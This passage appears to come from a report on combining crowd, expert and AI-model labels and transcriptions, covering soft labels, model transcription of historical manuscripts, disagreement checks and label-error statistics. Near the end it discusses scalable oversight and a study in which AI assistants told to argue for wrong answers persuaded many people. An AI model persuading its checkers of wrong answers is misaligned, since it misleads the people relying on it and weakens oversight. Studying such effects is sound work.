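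On the digits that readers disagreed on, a small network called LeNet was 69.8% accurate when trained on majority labels and 73.7% or 74.7% accurate when trained on soft labels, depending on how much weight an "unsure" answer received. Accuracy was measured against the original labels and varied by about two points between training runs. Pavlovic and colleagues consider the accuracy gain less important than the improvement in the models' probabilities on difficult digits. They measured that improvement by how closely the probabilities matched the spread of human answers, which soft labels train a model to reproduce.

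*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports a similar benefit. On difficult photographs, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.35 with hard labels and 0.49 with soft ones. The improvement was smaller on a dataset with fewer than seven labels per item.

### Dropping the items that divide readers

Another way to deal with disagreement is to remove the disputed items from the training set. This leaves more reliable labels but also easier items.

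In *Deep learning from the crowd*, Sucar, del Burgo and Serrano-Pérez (2026) measured the effect with Galaxy Zoo, a project in which nearly 100,000 volunteers sorted galaxies into six classes, giving an average of 38 answers per image. They used the most common answer as a hard label and measured agreement by squaring the share of votes for each class and adding the squares. This is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen volunteers gave the same answer, so a unanimous vote scores 1 and a 70–30 split scores 0.58. They then trained a model on all the galaxies above a given level of agreement.

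| Lowest agreement allowed in training | Training images | Accuracy on test galaxies above the same level | Accuracy on all test galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unanimous) | 6,166 | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| 0.9 | 21,410 | 99.7% | 74.0% |
| 0.7 | 108,031 | 99.8% | 85.8% |
| 0.5 | 230,593 | 99.2% | 89.5% |
| 0.3 | 397,476 | 93.1% | 90.9% |

The model trained only on unanimous galaxies did very well on unanimous test galaxies, but those make up only 1.4% of the collection. On the full test set it was wrong nearly a third of the time, and each step towards including more disputed galaxies in training improved the model. Sucar and colleagues conclude that higher agreement produces better models, but their results support this only for test galaxies that pass the same agreement filter as the training galaxies.

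The study did not compare easy and mixed sets of equal size, so part of that improvement may come from the larger number of training images. But the smallest set was evidently large enough for easy galaxies, since the model got 99% of them right.

Dropping disputed items to remove bad labels also changes the mix of classes in the training set. Elliptical galaxies made up 41% of the unanimous training set but 71% of the largest one. The unanimous set contained only six merging galaxies, compared with 5,884 in the largest.

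High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Small, faint or distant spirals often look elliptical because their arms are too dim to see, so many volunteers make the same mistake. The Galaxy Zoo team has estimated statistical corrections for this, but Sucar and colleagues used the original votes because corrected ones were not available for every class. A model that learns to label these spirals as elliptical still scores well on the test, because the test labels are also the volunteers' most common answers.

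The blood-cell study also left out the images that divided its experts, so even the 96.0% model might do worse in a laboratory.

If readers disagree because some were careless, a few more answers will usually settle the label, and the item can stay in the training set. But some items have no single correct answer. *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement between experts often reflects real ambiguity, and that the model should then learn the spread of answers as the ground truth. Forcing these items into one class teaches the model a distinction that isn't there. If they are dropped instead, the model has no examples of uncertainty to learn from and may give confident answers on similar items in use.

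For example, the person who made the reference labels for the webcam images of Mount Fuji relabelled 232 of them three months later and changed 54% of the exact labels. Where both labels described visibility, 94% of the new labels were within one class of the original, and 89% stayed on the same side of a simple division between good and poor views. Most of the disagreement was about where one class ended and the next began. When the reference label was "cloudy", other people chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%. Bible and colleagues recommend choosing categories no finer than readers can apply consistently. They also suggest asking for a rating from 0 to 100 and dividing it into classes afterwards.

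Unlike whether a view is cloudy, whether a patient has a tumour is a matter of fact, even if the image doesn't reveal it. An even split among readers is therefore better evidence of how unclear the image is than of whether the patient has a tumour. A biopsy or later follow-up can supply the label, and the image is worth keeping because the model will have to classify others like it.

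## Dividing transcription between machines and people

An organiser with a box of old letters may not need to train a model, because general-purpose AI models, already trained on huge collections of text and images, can transcribe a photographed page directly. On clear English handwriting they make so few mistakes that the main job left for people is finding them. On harder scripts, such models can produce whole lines that are not on the page.

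### From English letters to medieval Latin

In November 2025, the historian Mark Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, totalling about 10,000 words. Humphries describes the results in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*. The model's character error rate was 1.67% and its word error rate was 4.42%. Many of the errors were in punctuation, capitalisation and other details that are often ambiguous in old handwriting. Excluding punctuation and capitalisation errors, the rates were 0.69% and 1.33%, which means fewer than three wrong words on a 200-word page. Each page cost about one cent to transcribe.

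Humphries compares Gemini's 1.67% error rate to that of an expert human typist, but the evidence is indirect because no person transcribed the same documents. The comparison relies on a 1980s study of professional typists, in which experienced typists got 0.95% of characters wrong and novices 3.2%. Gemini's rate falls between the two, but the typists were copying typewritten text, which is easier to read than handwriting.

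Gemini also makes different mistakes from typists, who mostly hit the wrong key, which often leaves a misspelling that somebody can notice later. About 61% of Gemini's errors changed the original into something more usual, such as a standard spelling or a capital letter, so they look right.

Medieval court records are much harder to transcribe. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with Latin records from 1272 to 1461, in which scribes left letters out of about half the words. The scribes also wrote *i*, *n* and *m* as one, two and three short vertical strokes, so a row of strokes can stand for several combinations of letters. A trained reader can take five minutes on a single line.

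Three published models for medieval handwriting had word error rates between 60% and 81%. Zhang and colleagues trained their own model on about 3,600 lines that specialists had transcribed, and its word error rate was 20.6%. Adding statistics about which words tend to follow each other cut the rate to 17.8%. Having Gemini 3 Pro correct the draft without seeing the image then cut it to 11.9%.

Gemini 3 Pro was unreliable when working directly from the images. It got fewer than 30% of the words wrong in three of the 20 test cases, but in nine it produced text that was not in the manuscript, and in two it returned nothing. The test dates from December 2025, so newer models may do better.

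Correcting the draft also made some of the remaining errors harder to find. Zhang and colleagues examined four lines from a case older than any in their training set. The draft had ten errors, nine of which were obvious misspellings or nonsense. After Gemini's corrections there were four, but three of them were plausible Latin. A historian who sees the nonsense word "peris" will go back to the manuscript, but has no reason to check "eam", which Gemini had put in place of a correct "ea". The researchers therefore advise keeping the uncorrected draft beside the corrected one.

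Models have failed on other old scripts in ways that are much easier to spot. In *ATHAAR* (2026), a test on medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, Gemini 3 Flash produced 4,037 characters instead of 11 where a scribe had stretched a pen stroke along the line. That one line raised the character error rate for its part of the collection from 18.9% to 74.3%. A program can catch such failures by comparing the length of the output with the length of the line.

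A little expert work can make machine transcription of such scripts more accurate. *Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (2026) reports that further training on three pages of a manuscript cut one measure of transcription error by 15% to 34%, depending on the page layout.

### Students and a model on the same pages

Few studies have people and a model transcribe the same material. Griesshaber and Streb (2025) did so in *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*, using printed lists of German patents from 1877 to 1918, many in Gothic type. Two student assistants transcribed 41 pages, one from each volume, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro. The students then corrected their work until the researchers believed it was free of errors, and the corrected text served as the reference.

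The model's text was closer to the reference on 27 pages and the students' first attempt was closer on 13, with one tie. The students skipped some entries and swapped digits, for example typing 299187 for 299178. They produced acceptable versions of 1,358 of the 1,385 entries, compared with 1,378 for the model after a second program joined entries that ran across two columns.

The model made fewer serious mistakes, but some of them were stranger. It invented part of one patent's title, added four words to the end of another entry and replaced "Versteinung" (petrification) with "Verkoksung" (coking). The students did better on titles and patent holders' names, mainly because they kept the old-fashioned long *s*, which the model replaced with a modern one.

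The comparison probably favours the model, because Griesshaber and Streb refined its instructions on the same 41 pages. The students were also not experts and needed a reading aid for the Gothic type. Even so, the models were far cheaper. Running them on all 9,562 pages cost $1,196, while the researchers estimate that students would have needed about 19,000 hours, which would cost at least €245,000 at the minimum wage.

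### Sending people only the disputed words

Even with only three errors on a 200-word page, rereading the whole page to find them is slow. In 2026, Humphries described a faster method in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*. Two other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, transcribed the same documents. A program flagged every word where either differed from Gemini 3 Pro, and a person checked only those words against the image.

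ReCAPTCHA used the same principle with two OCR programs, leaving about a quarter of the words in a typical book for people to transcribe. Better models reduce that share to about 4%.

Gemini 3 Pro made 139 errors in 10,060 words, not counting punctuation and capitals. The other two models raised 374 flags, covering 3.7% of the text. Of these, 106 marked real errors, or 76% of the 139. The other 268 were false alarms, so a person had to check about 3.5 flags for each error found. Checking 374 words at random would have found about five errors.

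Correcting the 106 errors leaves 33 and lowers the word error rate from 1.38% to 0.33%, assuming the person settles every flag correctly. If they fix only 90% of the flagged errors and introduce errors into 2% of the flagged words that were already right, about 49 errors remain, or 0.49%, which is about a third of the original number.

Letting the other models make the corrections themselves would have been much worse. A program that accepted every change they proposed would have fixed at most 106 words and spoiled 268. Humphries found that asking one model to correct another's work used to help, but that the latest models introduce about as many errors as they remove.

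He has also given figures for other combinations of checking models.

| Models checking Gemini 3 Pro | Words flagged | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 211 | 74 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 280 | 89 | 50 |
| Both | 374 | 106 | 33 |
| Both, plus OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | about 800 | about 121 | about 18 |

Extra models bring diminishing returns, much as extra readers do. Flash flags about three words for each error it catches. Adding GPT-5.5 to the other two models catches about 15 more errors but roughly doubles the number of words to review, with around 30 extra flags for each additional error caught. Humphries decided this was not worth the effort.

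The table also shows that the models tend to miss the same errors. Flash missed 65 of the 139 errors and Opus missed 50. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 23 errors (65 × 50/139), but both missed 33.

### Mistakes that all the models make

In all 33 cases, the three models gave the same wrong text, so there was no disagreement to flag. About a third were old spellings that the models had silently modernised, such as "Mooss" changed to "Moose". Another third were page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page, where the question was often whether to record a partly unreadable word as, for example, "pow" or "pow[er]". The rest were three misread dates or numbers, two small insertions and five deletions.

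The modernised spellings come from shared expectations, as does many people's misreading of a smudged "clear" as "dear". The models all learned from text in which "moose" is far more common than "mooss".

Agreement between models is still useful evidence. Only about one in 290 of the 9,686 unflagged words was wrong, compared with more than one in four of the flagged words. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) classified texts by majority vote among eleven models. They treat agreement as a sign of relative confidence and do not assume that it makes a label valid.

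How much these errors matter depends on the purpose. Modernised spelling can help someone searching for every mention of a moose, but it is a serious problem for someone studying how people spelled, because the errors all go in the same direction and more text will not cancel them out. Humphries writes that none of the remaining errors would change the meaning of a document. That seems too generous, since a misread date could put a letter in the wrong year.

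A check can catch some shared errors without rereading the word. Each German patent had its own number, so a repeated number pointed to a mistake. On one page the bottom of a 9 was so faint that Gemini read patent 609 as 600. This duplicated the number of the real patent 600, so a program sent the entry to a person. The check would have worked even if every model and every person had misread the 9. Similar checks are possible for diaries, which usually run in date order, and for account books, which have totals. For spelling, a program could list words that appear in both modern and older forms in the same writer's letters.

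### Two pairs of models and a final reviewer

The person checking the flags can also make mistakes, and Humphries's workflow has nothing to catch them. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) adds a second check. Two models from different companies transcribe a page, and a person settles any differences between them. A different pair of models and a different person do the same. A program then compares the two versions and sends any differences to a final reviewer.

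Yi measured the accuracy of this design on one page of a printed French directory of physicians. The four models had word error rates between 4.4% and 14.1%. The two people's corrected versions had rates of 3.0% and 0.8%, and the final review lowered the rate to 0.3%. Having two versions helped partly because one person had accidentally left a whole entry blank.

The final reviewer was also one of the two people who had settled the earlier disagreements. Yi acknowledges that this makes the design less independent, and argues that a separate reviewer would have left fewer errors. One of the page's two remaining errors supports this. The accent in the surname Douvillé looks like a speck of dirt, and the reviewer accepted "Douville", their own earlier answer. A different reviewer might have caught the error, though one page is too little evidence to show how much a separate reviewer would help.

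The other error shows that the models' errors were not fully independent. The surname Taibout is split across two lines, and the hyphen looks like a faded letter. Three of the four models gave "Taitbout". The person who settled the one disagreement also chose "Taitbout", so the two finished versions matched and the final reviewer never saw the name. If the models' errors had been independent, Yi's formula would put the chance of such a mistake at less than one in 25,000 for each of the 380 items on the page. The three models and the person made the same error because they were all looking at the same misleading mark.

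### Where human eyes may still help

People are most useful as a check on models if the two make different mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average score fell to 86% when they had to be right on all four tries at each of four similar questions.

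Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of 24 models on a different set of visual tasks, attributed 53% of failures to perception.

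Longer reasoning does little to fix this. It raised the models' consistent success by 28 percentage points on following awkward instructions, but by only six points on reading text in images and two on counting. Humphries likewise got the best transcriptions from Gemini 3 Pro with its reasoning set to the minimum.

Models and people often found different questions hard. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Reading text in images was among the easiest types for people but among the hardest for models. The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one set of four similar spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three caused few failures.

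The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored higher than people working alone. It got 97.8% on the full set, while people got 90.8% of the questions they tried right. The study cannot show how often a human crowd would fail, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of four people had solved it. A vote among any three of those people would therefore have been right every time.

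The choice of questions also strongly affects the models' scores. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the remaining questions within three tries, although it had scored 96.8% on Humanity's First Exam with a single try. The best model solved 62.7% of the questions about reading text. An ordinary page of handwriting will contain a much smaller share of such hard cases.

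These tests are therefore a better guide to where models fail than to how often. Neither Kelly and colleagues nor Su and colleagues set out to test manuscripts, but position, overlap and counting matter on a manuscript page too. The models may agree on every word and still put some in the wrong place, so a person may be most useful for checking which line a marginal note belongs to, whether a stroke crosses out a word, and which row of a table a faint figure is in.

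### Choosing who reads what

An organiser can decide how to divide the work by running a trial on about 20 pages that cover the full range of handwriting and damage. Two experts should transcribe these pages separately and settle their differences. They need to decide in advance which mistakes matter, since a modernised spelling may be harmless in a search index but unacceptable in a published edition.

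The organiser should next run at least two models from different companies on the same pages and look for invented and missing lines before calculating any averages. One runaway line can distort the error rate, and one invented line can mislead a historian more than a dozen misspellings can. If the models don't invent or skip lines, the organiser can count the errors their disagreements catch and the flags this takes, and see what kinds of error are left.

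Finally, a few volunteers and an expert should each read the flagged words. It is safer to hide the models' suggestions until they have typed an answer, because the readers of blurred text seldom rejected a plausible guess they were shown. They should see the whole line, since the surrounding words may help them identify the flagged one.

| What the test shows | Who should do the work |
|---|---|
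| The models make few errors, and none that matter for the purpose | A model, with occasional spot checks |
| Disagreements catch most errors, and volunteers read the flagged words well | Models first, then two or three volunteers for each flagged word |
| Disagreements catch most errors, but the flagged words need specialist knowledge | Models first, then an expert for the flagged words |
| The models invent lines or make too many errors, but most volunteers can read the pages | A crowd of volunteers |
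| Neither the models nor the volunteers can read the pages | Experts, whose transcriptions can then train a model |

For a collection of 1,000 pages like Humphries's, a model alone would leave about 2,800 wrong words. Two checking models would raise about 7,500 flags. A person spending ten seconds on each flag could settle them in 21 hours and leave about 660 errors. Whether a further reduction is worthwhile depends on what the errors are. Having a person check every date, number and name, even where the models agree, may be enough.

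Checking the words a machine has flagged saves time only if there aren't too many of them. If a volunteer types clear handwriting at three seconds a word and takes ten seconds to settle a flag, typing the whole page is quicker once more than 30% of the words are flagged. The limit is much higher for medieval Latin. An expert who takes five minutes to transcribe a line of about 17 words spends nearly 18 seconds on each word, so even a poor draft may save time.

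The organiser should also check a large sample of the words on which the models agree. At a rate of one error in 290 words, an organiser who checked 60 words would find no errors about four times out of five, and would need to check nearly 900 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

The 20 test pages are worth keeping because companies replace their models often and a new version can be worse at this task. Google has withdrawn the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Humphries tested. When he ran its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same documents, the character error rate rose from 1.67% to 2.30%.

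## Using human labels to test machine systems

A model's test score is usually the share of its answers that match the reference labels. People sometimes get those labels wrong, so a model can lose credit for a correct answer or gain it for making the same mistake. Anyone testing a machine against human answers needs some idea of how many labels are wrong and whether people and the machine tend to fail on the same items.

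### Where true answers come from

Researchers can be certain of the true answer if they create the item themselves. Little and colleagues wrote their passages before blurring them, and Tangen and colleagues knew whose fingers had left each print. But items made this way can be unrealistic. An image filter doesn't damage text the way damp and fading ink do, so a model may cope well with one kind of damage and badly with the other.

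A biopsy or later follow-up shows whether a real case was cancer without relying on anyone's reading of the image. But doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so a test set of biopsied lesions leaves out cancers that nobody suspected. Follow-up catches some of those, though it can take years, and a tumour that appears later may not have been visible on the original scan.

Expert consensus is quicker and works for almost any image, but experts with similar training can share a mistake. Keeping only the items on which they all agree, as in the blood-cell study, removes many careless errors but also the hardest cases. For text, the usual method is double typing, where two people type everything separately and a third settles the differences. This catches typing errors but misses a faint 9 that both typists read as a 0, because the third person checks only the entries that differ.

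Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement and split its error into parts. They write reader *i*'s label for item *j* on occasion *t* as

$$Y_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true value, $\beta_j$ is error that comes from the item, $\rho_i$ is the reader's lasting tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary lapse. Pooling readers whose tendencies differ reduces $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_{ijt}$, but not $\beta_j$.

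Reference labels can also contain a machine's mistakes. For *BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026), a collection of traffic-camera images from Bengaluru, a detection model called RT-DETRv2 first drew boxes around the vehicles. Volunteers then corrected the boxes, deleted false ones and added boxes for missed vehicles. About five people checked each image, and a majority vote set the final labels. If the model and most volunteers missed a distant motorcycle, it is absent from the reference labels, and no model is penalised for missing it. Sharma and colleagues then tested several detectors on these labels, including RT-DETRv2, which may have an advantage because it drew the first boxes.

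### Two directories of physicians

The printed *American Medical Directory* lists physicians by town, with abbreviations for each one's schooling and licence. The 1912 and 1921 editions each have roughly 140,000 to 150,000 entries. In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five machine transcriptions of these editions with a double-typed transcription. The table shows how many records they could match by page and name.

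| Machine method | Typed records that the machine also had, 1912 | Same, 1921 | Machine records that the typists also had, 1912 | Same, 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by coding agents, applied to OCR text | 97.4% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, using images and OCR text | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| The two methods above, combined | 97.8% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
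| An open-weight language model, using the same OCR text | 95.9% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 96.1% |
| The same language model, using open-source OCR | 93.6% | 92.7% | 96.5% | 94.9% |

The best two methods matched the typists on about 97% to 98% of records. Nobody knows how often the typists were wrong, so this is a measure of agreement and not of accuracy. Dahl and colleagues give a simple formula for the difference. If the machine is wrong on a fraction $e_m$ of records and the typists on a fraction $e_r$, and they err independently and never make the same wrong entry, they agree on a fraction

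$$A=(1-e_m)(1-e_r)$$

If the machine and the typists agree on 98% of records, the machine could be perfect and the typists wrong on 2%, the typists could be perfect and the machine wrong on 2%, or each could be wrong on about 1%, on different records. In all three cases the machine's accuracy is at least as high as the agreement. It can be lower if they make the same mistakes. For example, if both make the same wrong entry on 1% of records and differ on another 2%, they still agree on 98%, but the machine may be right on only 97%.

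There are signs that the typists made mistakes. They worked in 2022 from poorer scans than the machines used, and some columns were illegible. The researchers left out the pages with known gaps, which were about 10% of those typed for 1912 and 16% for 1921. When they put the 1921 pages back, the share of machine records with a typed match fell by about 1.6 percentage points for every method, because each physician the typists had skipped now counted as a machine error. Agreement was also lower on pages where the typists had marked at least 5% of entries as uncertain, though poor print on those pages could have caused errors by the typists or the machines.

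In the combined transcription of the 1921 edition, 2,327 machine records had no typed counterpart, and 1,569 typed records had no machine counterpart. Some of these are probably the same physician under two spellings. The rest could be real entries missing from one transcription or false entries in the other, and finding out which requires checking the page images.

Agreement between the machine methods is weak evidence too, since four of the five used the same OCR text. A name garbled in that text could be wrong in all four transcriptions.

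Another problem is that tuning a machine to match the reference can make it copy the typists' habits. The combined method's counties at first matched only 91% of the typists' entries for 1921. The researchers then added a cleaning rule, which they chose by comparing its results with the typed version, and the figure rose to 97%. Most of that gain may be real, but we can't use the typed version to measure how much comes from copying the typists' habits.

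Processing a page with the commercial OCR and Gemini cost about €0.03, excluding engineering and review, compared with €14.70 for double typing. Dahl and colleagues plan to check disagreements against the page images and build a verified sample, which would let them measure accuracy for the first time.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Two people who misread a surname will often produce different misspellings, so the formula for the directories assumes that wrong entries never match. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong answers always match. A model gets a point if it and the label are both right, or if both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is *a* and a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors, its expected score is

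$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to nine because label errors multiply every gap by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. An organiser who knows *e* can recover a model's true accuracy by subtracting *e* from its score and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*.

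We can test this formula with the blood-cell experiment on the DiagnosUs app, because Epping and colleagues scored each model against both the crowd's labels and the experts' agreed answers. When five users voted on each photograph, 79.2% of the resulting labels were right, and a model trained on such labels was right on 83.0% of photographs it had not seen. The formula predicts that the model would agree with the crowd's labels on 0.83 × 0.792 + 0.17 × 0.208, or 69%, of photographs, but the measured agreement was 77%.

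The difference shows how often the model and the crowd were wrong together. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.5% of photographs (0.17 × 0.208). A score of 77% means both were wrong on 7.4%. The model was therefore wrong on 36% of the photographs the crowd had mislabelled, but on only 12% of those the crowd had labelled correctly.

The same calculation works for two other sets of labels from the app.

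| Crowd labels | Labels that were right | Model's true accuracy | Score the formula predicts | Measured score | Wrong labels that the model matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes-or-no votes | 79.2% | 83.0% | 69% | 77.0% | 36% |
| All yes-or-no votes (about 62) | 88.2% | 89.7% | 80% | 90.7% | 54% |
| Five corrected probabilities | 83.9% | 89.5% | 77% | 79.9% | 20% |

Collecting more votes improved the labels but made the model's score more misleading. The mistakes left after a large vote are mostly ones that readers share, and the model matched more than half of them. Its score of 90.7% was higher than its true accuracy, although wrong labels are expected to lower a good model's score. Correcting each reader's bias first left errors that the model matched less often, so the resulting score came closest to the value given by the formula.

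The last two models were almost equally accurate, but their scores differ by 11 points. Anyone who saw only the scores would have preferred one model because of errors in the labels.

These models were trained on labels from the same crowd that labelled the test photographs, which partly explains the shared errors. A model trained on other data might share fewer of them. But it would still be tested on the same misleading cells, so the formula is safest as a rough guide to what happens when errors are independent.

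### Which people the machine has to beat

Whether a model beats "human performance" depends on which people the researchers tested and how they combined the answers. For the blood cells, the average app user who answered yes or no scored 69.8%, the majority vote scored 88.2%, and a crowd with corrected probabilities scored 96.7%. The model in the middle row of the table scored 89.7%, which is 20 points above the average user, slightly above the majority vote, and seven points below the corrected crowd.

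Some researchers use the best human attempt as the baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the better result. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, and they had the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems. This standard is demanding, and it may be higher than any single person meets. It also rises with the number of experts, even if their skill stays the same. If two experts each succeed on a random half of the tasks, at least one of them succeeds on 75%. With three experts, the figure is 88%.

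In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms rather than comparing it with the top scorer, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Their sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the system. That sample suits a test of general ability, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model on mammograms needs to know how it compares with radiologists.

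*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks for details that would help with any human baseline. Under the standard, researchers should state what resources the participants had, how long they spent and, if they are called experts, their field of expertise. Researchers should also report important differences between the human and machine tests, and justify the summary figure for human performance if it is neither the average nor the measure used for the model.

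For perceptual tasks, a report should include the size of the human group. It could give results for the average single reader, the vote of a stated number of readers, and at least one expert, all on the same items. It should also state whether the model had several tries, because a vote among 50 outputs from one model is not comparable with one person's first answer.

### Crowd checks of a model's internal features

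Researchers also use crowds to check claims about what happens inside a model. An image-recognition network contains thousands of units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every image. One neuron's activation might be high for pictures of lizards, for example. Several programs now automatically write descriptions of what activates each neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used Mechanical Turk workers to find out which programs write the best descriptions.

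Earlier studies had mostly shown people the images that activated a neuron most strongly and asked whether a description of the neuron fitted them. The description "lizard" can pass that test even if the neuron is inactive for most lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues instead had workers mark which images contained a lizard, without reference to the neuron, and estimated the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activations across a whole collection of images.

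Marking every image three times would have cost about $600 per description. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image, to pick the images likely to affect the correlation most, then weighted each image to correct for the uneven selection. This method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as choosing images at random.

Workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts. This error rate is a serious problem when a concept is rare. If ten images in 1,000 contain a lizard, workers will mark about nine of them, along with about 129 of the 990 that don't.

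The researchers compared three ways of combining the ratings: the average, a majority vote, and a calculation that starts from a prior, which is an estimate of how likely the image is to contain the concept before anyone has looked. With a prior of π, an error rate of η, and *y* workers saying yes and *n* saying no, the odds that the concept is present are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

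This is the weighted vote from earlier, with every worker equally reliable. Two yes answers raise the probability to 98% if the prior is 50% for every image, but to only 31% if it is 1%.

A fixed prior of 1% worked about as well as a majority vote. Using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior gave the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings. The final study used this method on 1,000 descriptions, with two workers rating each of 90 images per description, and cost $720.

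Using fewer human labels makes the check depend more on SigLIP. When the two workers disagree, their answers cancel out, leaving only SigLIP's estimate. Even when they agree, that estimate can outweigh their answers. If SigLIP's estimated chance of a lizard is 0.1%, two yes answers raise it to only 4%.

This matters because the winning program had used SigLIP to write its descriptions. On one of the two networks, its average correlation was 0.151 with the fixed prior and 0.238 with SigLIP's. Oikarinen and colleagues reported both sets of results, and the same program came first on both networks with either prior, so its win did not depend on which prior was used. The choice of prior did change the order of second and third place on the other network. SigLIP also chose the images in every case, so neither set of results is fully independent of it.

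### When the machine is better than each checker

Readers may have to check a system that is more accurate than any of them. Pooling their judgements could help if the group is more accurate than the system on the items where the system is weak, or if each member checks the part they understand.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an AI rater at judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI rater searched the web, judged each sentence up to 50 times and took the most common verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for votes among about five or six people. If people's errors had been independent, a vote among five would have been right about 90% of the time, so shared errors kept the crowd from beating the AI rater.

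The crowd still helped where the AI rater's verdicts were inconsistent. For 280 sentences, no more than 62% of its verdicts on each sentence agreed. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of these sentences, compared with 71.3% for the human vote. Using the human vote for these sentences and the AI rater for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the web pages and quotations that the AI rater had found. However, the reference labels came from other human raters, so any mistakes common among people would have counted in the crowd's favour.

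Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, develop the idea of dividing the work among specialists. Suppose a diagnosis has four possible answers, each from a different branch of medicine, and no doctor can choose among all four. The organiser picks one answer at random and asks the matching specialist whether it is correct. A heart specialist may be able to rule out a heart problem without knowing what the actual problem is.

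Ruling out one answer per question is enough to estimate a model's accuracy. With *K* possible answers, let *q* be the share of these questions on which the model avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. The estimate is

$$\hat A=(K-1)q-(K-2)$$

On questions with four choices, a model that avoids the answer excluded by a specialist 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The correction is necessary because a wrong answer still avoids the excluded one two times out of three. For a model of this accuracy, the method needs almost four times as many labels as a test with full answers. It also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If 2% of the answers they rule out are actually correct, the estimate falls from 70% to 66%.

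The specialists in this design never see the model's answer, so a persuasive answer can't sway them. But the method only estimates how often the model is wrong overall, so someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is safe to use still has to read it.

Pooling may fail at the reading stage. A convincing wrong answer affects everyone who reads it, like a smudge that turns "clear" into "dear". If it persuades 60% of readers, a majority vote of 25 independent readers will accept it 85% of the time.

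In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult two-choice questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and then answered again. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people received no feedback on their answers, the wrong assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and the right ones 38%. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong assistants persuaded them 21% of the time and the right ones 67%.

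An average of 48% is just below the point where a large vote would start to fail, so it would probably fail on some of the questions. The experiment probably overstates the danger from ordinary output, because the assistants were instructed to persuade. The effect of feedback is less encouraging, because checkers rarely get quick feedback on the items that most need checking.

People judging whether media are AI-made can share an error. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) analysed comments on a Reddit forum devoted to this question. Commenters who explained their reasoning were right 66% of the time, and the majority vote on each post was right 64% of the time. On the 20 posts with three such comments, the majority was right on only nine, whereas the majority of three independent people with 66% accuracy would be expected to be right on about 15.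 Nine of the 11 mistakes were real items that the majority called AI, which fits the commenters' general tendency to suspect AI. Votes on posts with more than four such comments were right 85% of the time, which suggests that larger groups can help, although those posts may have been easier, and commenters on a public forum can read one another's views.

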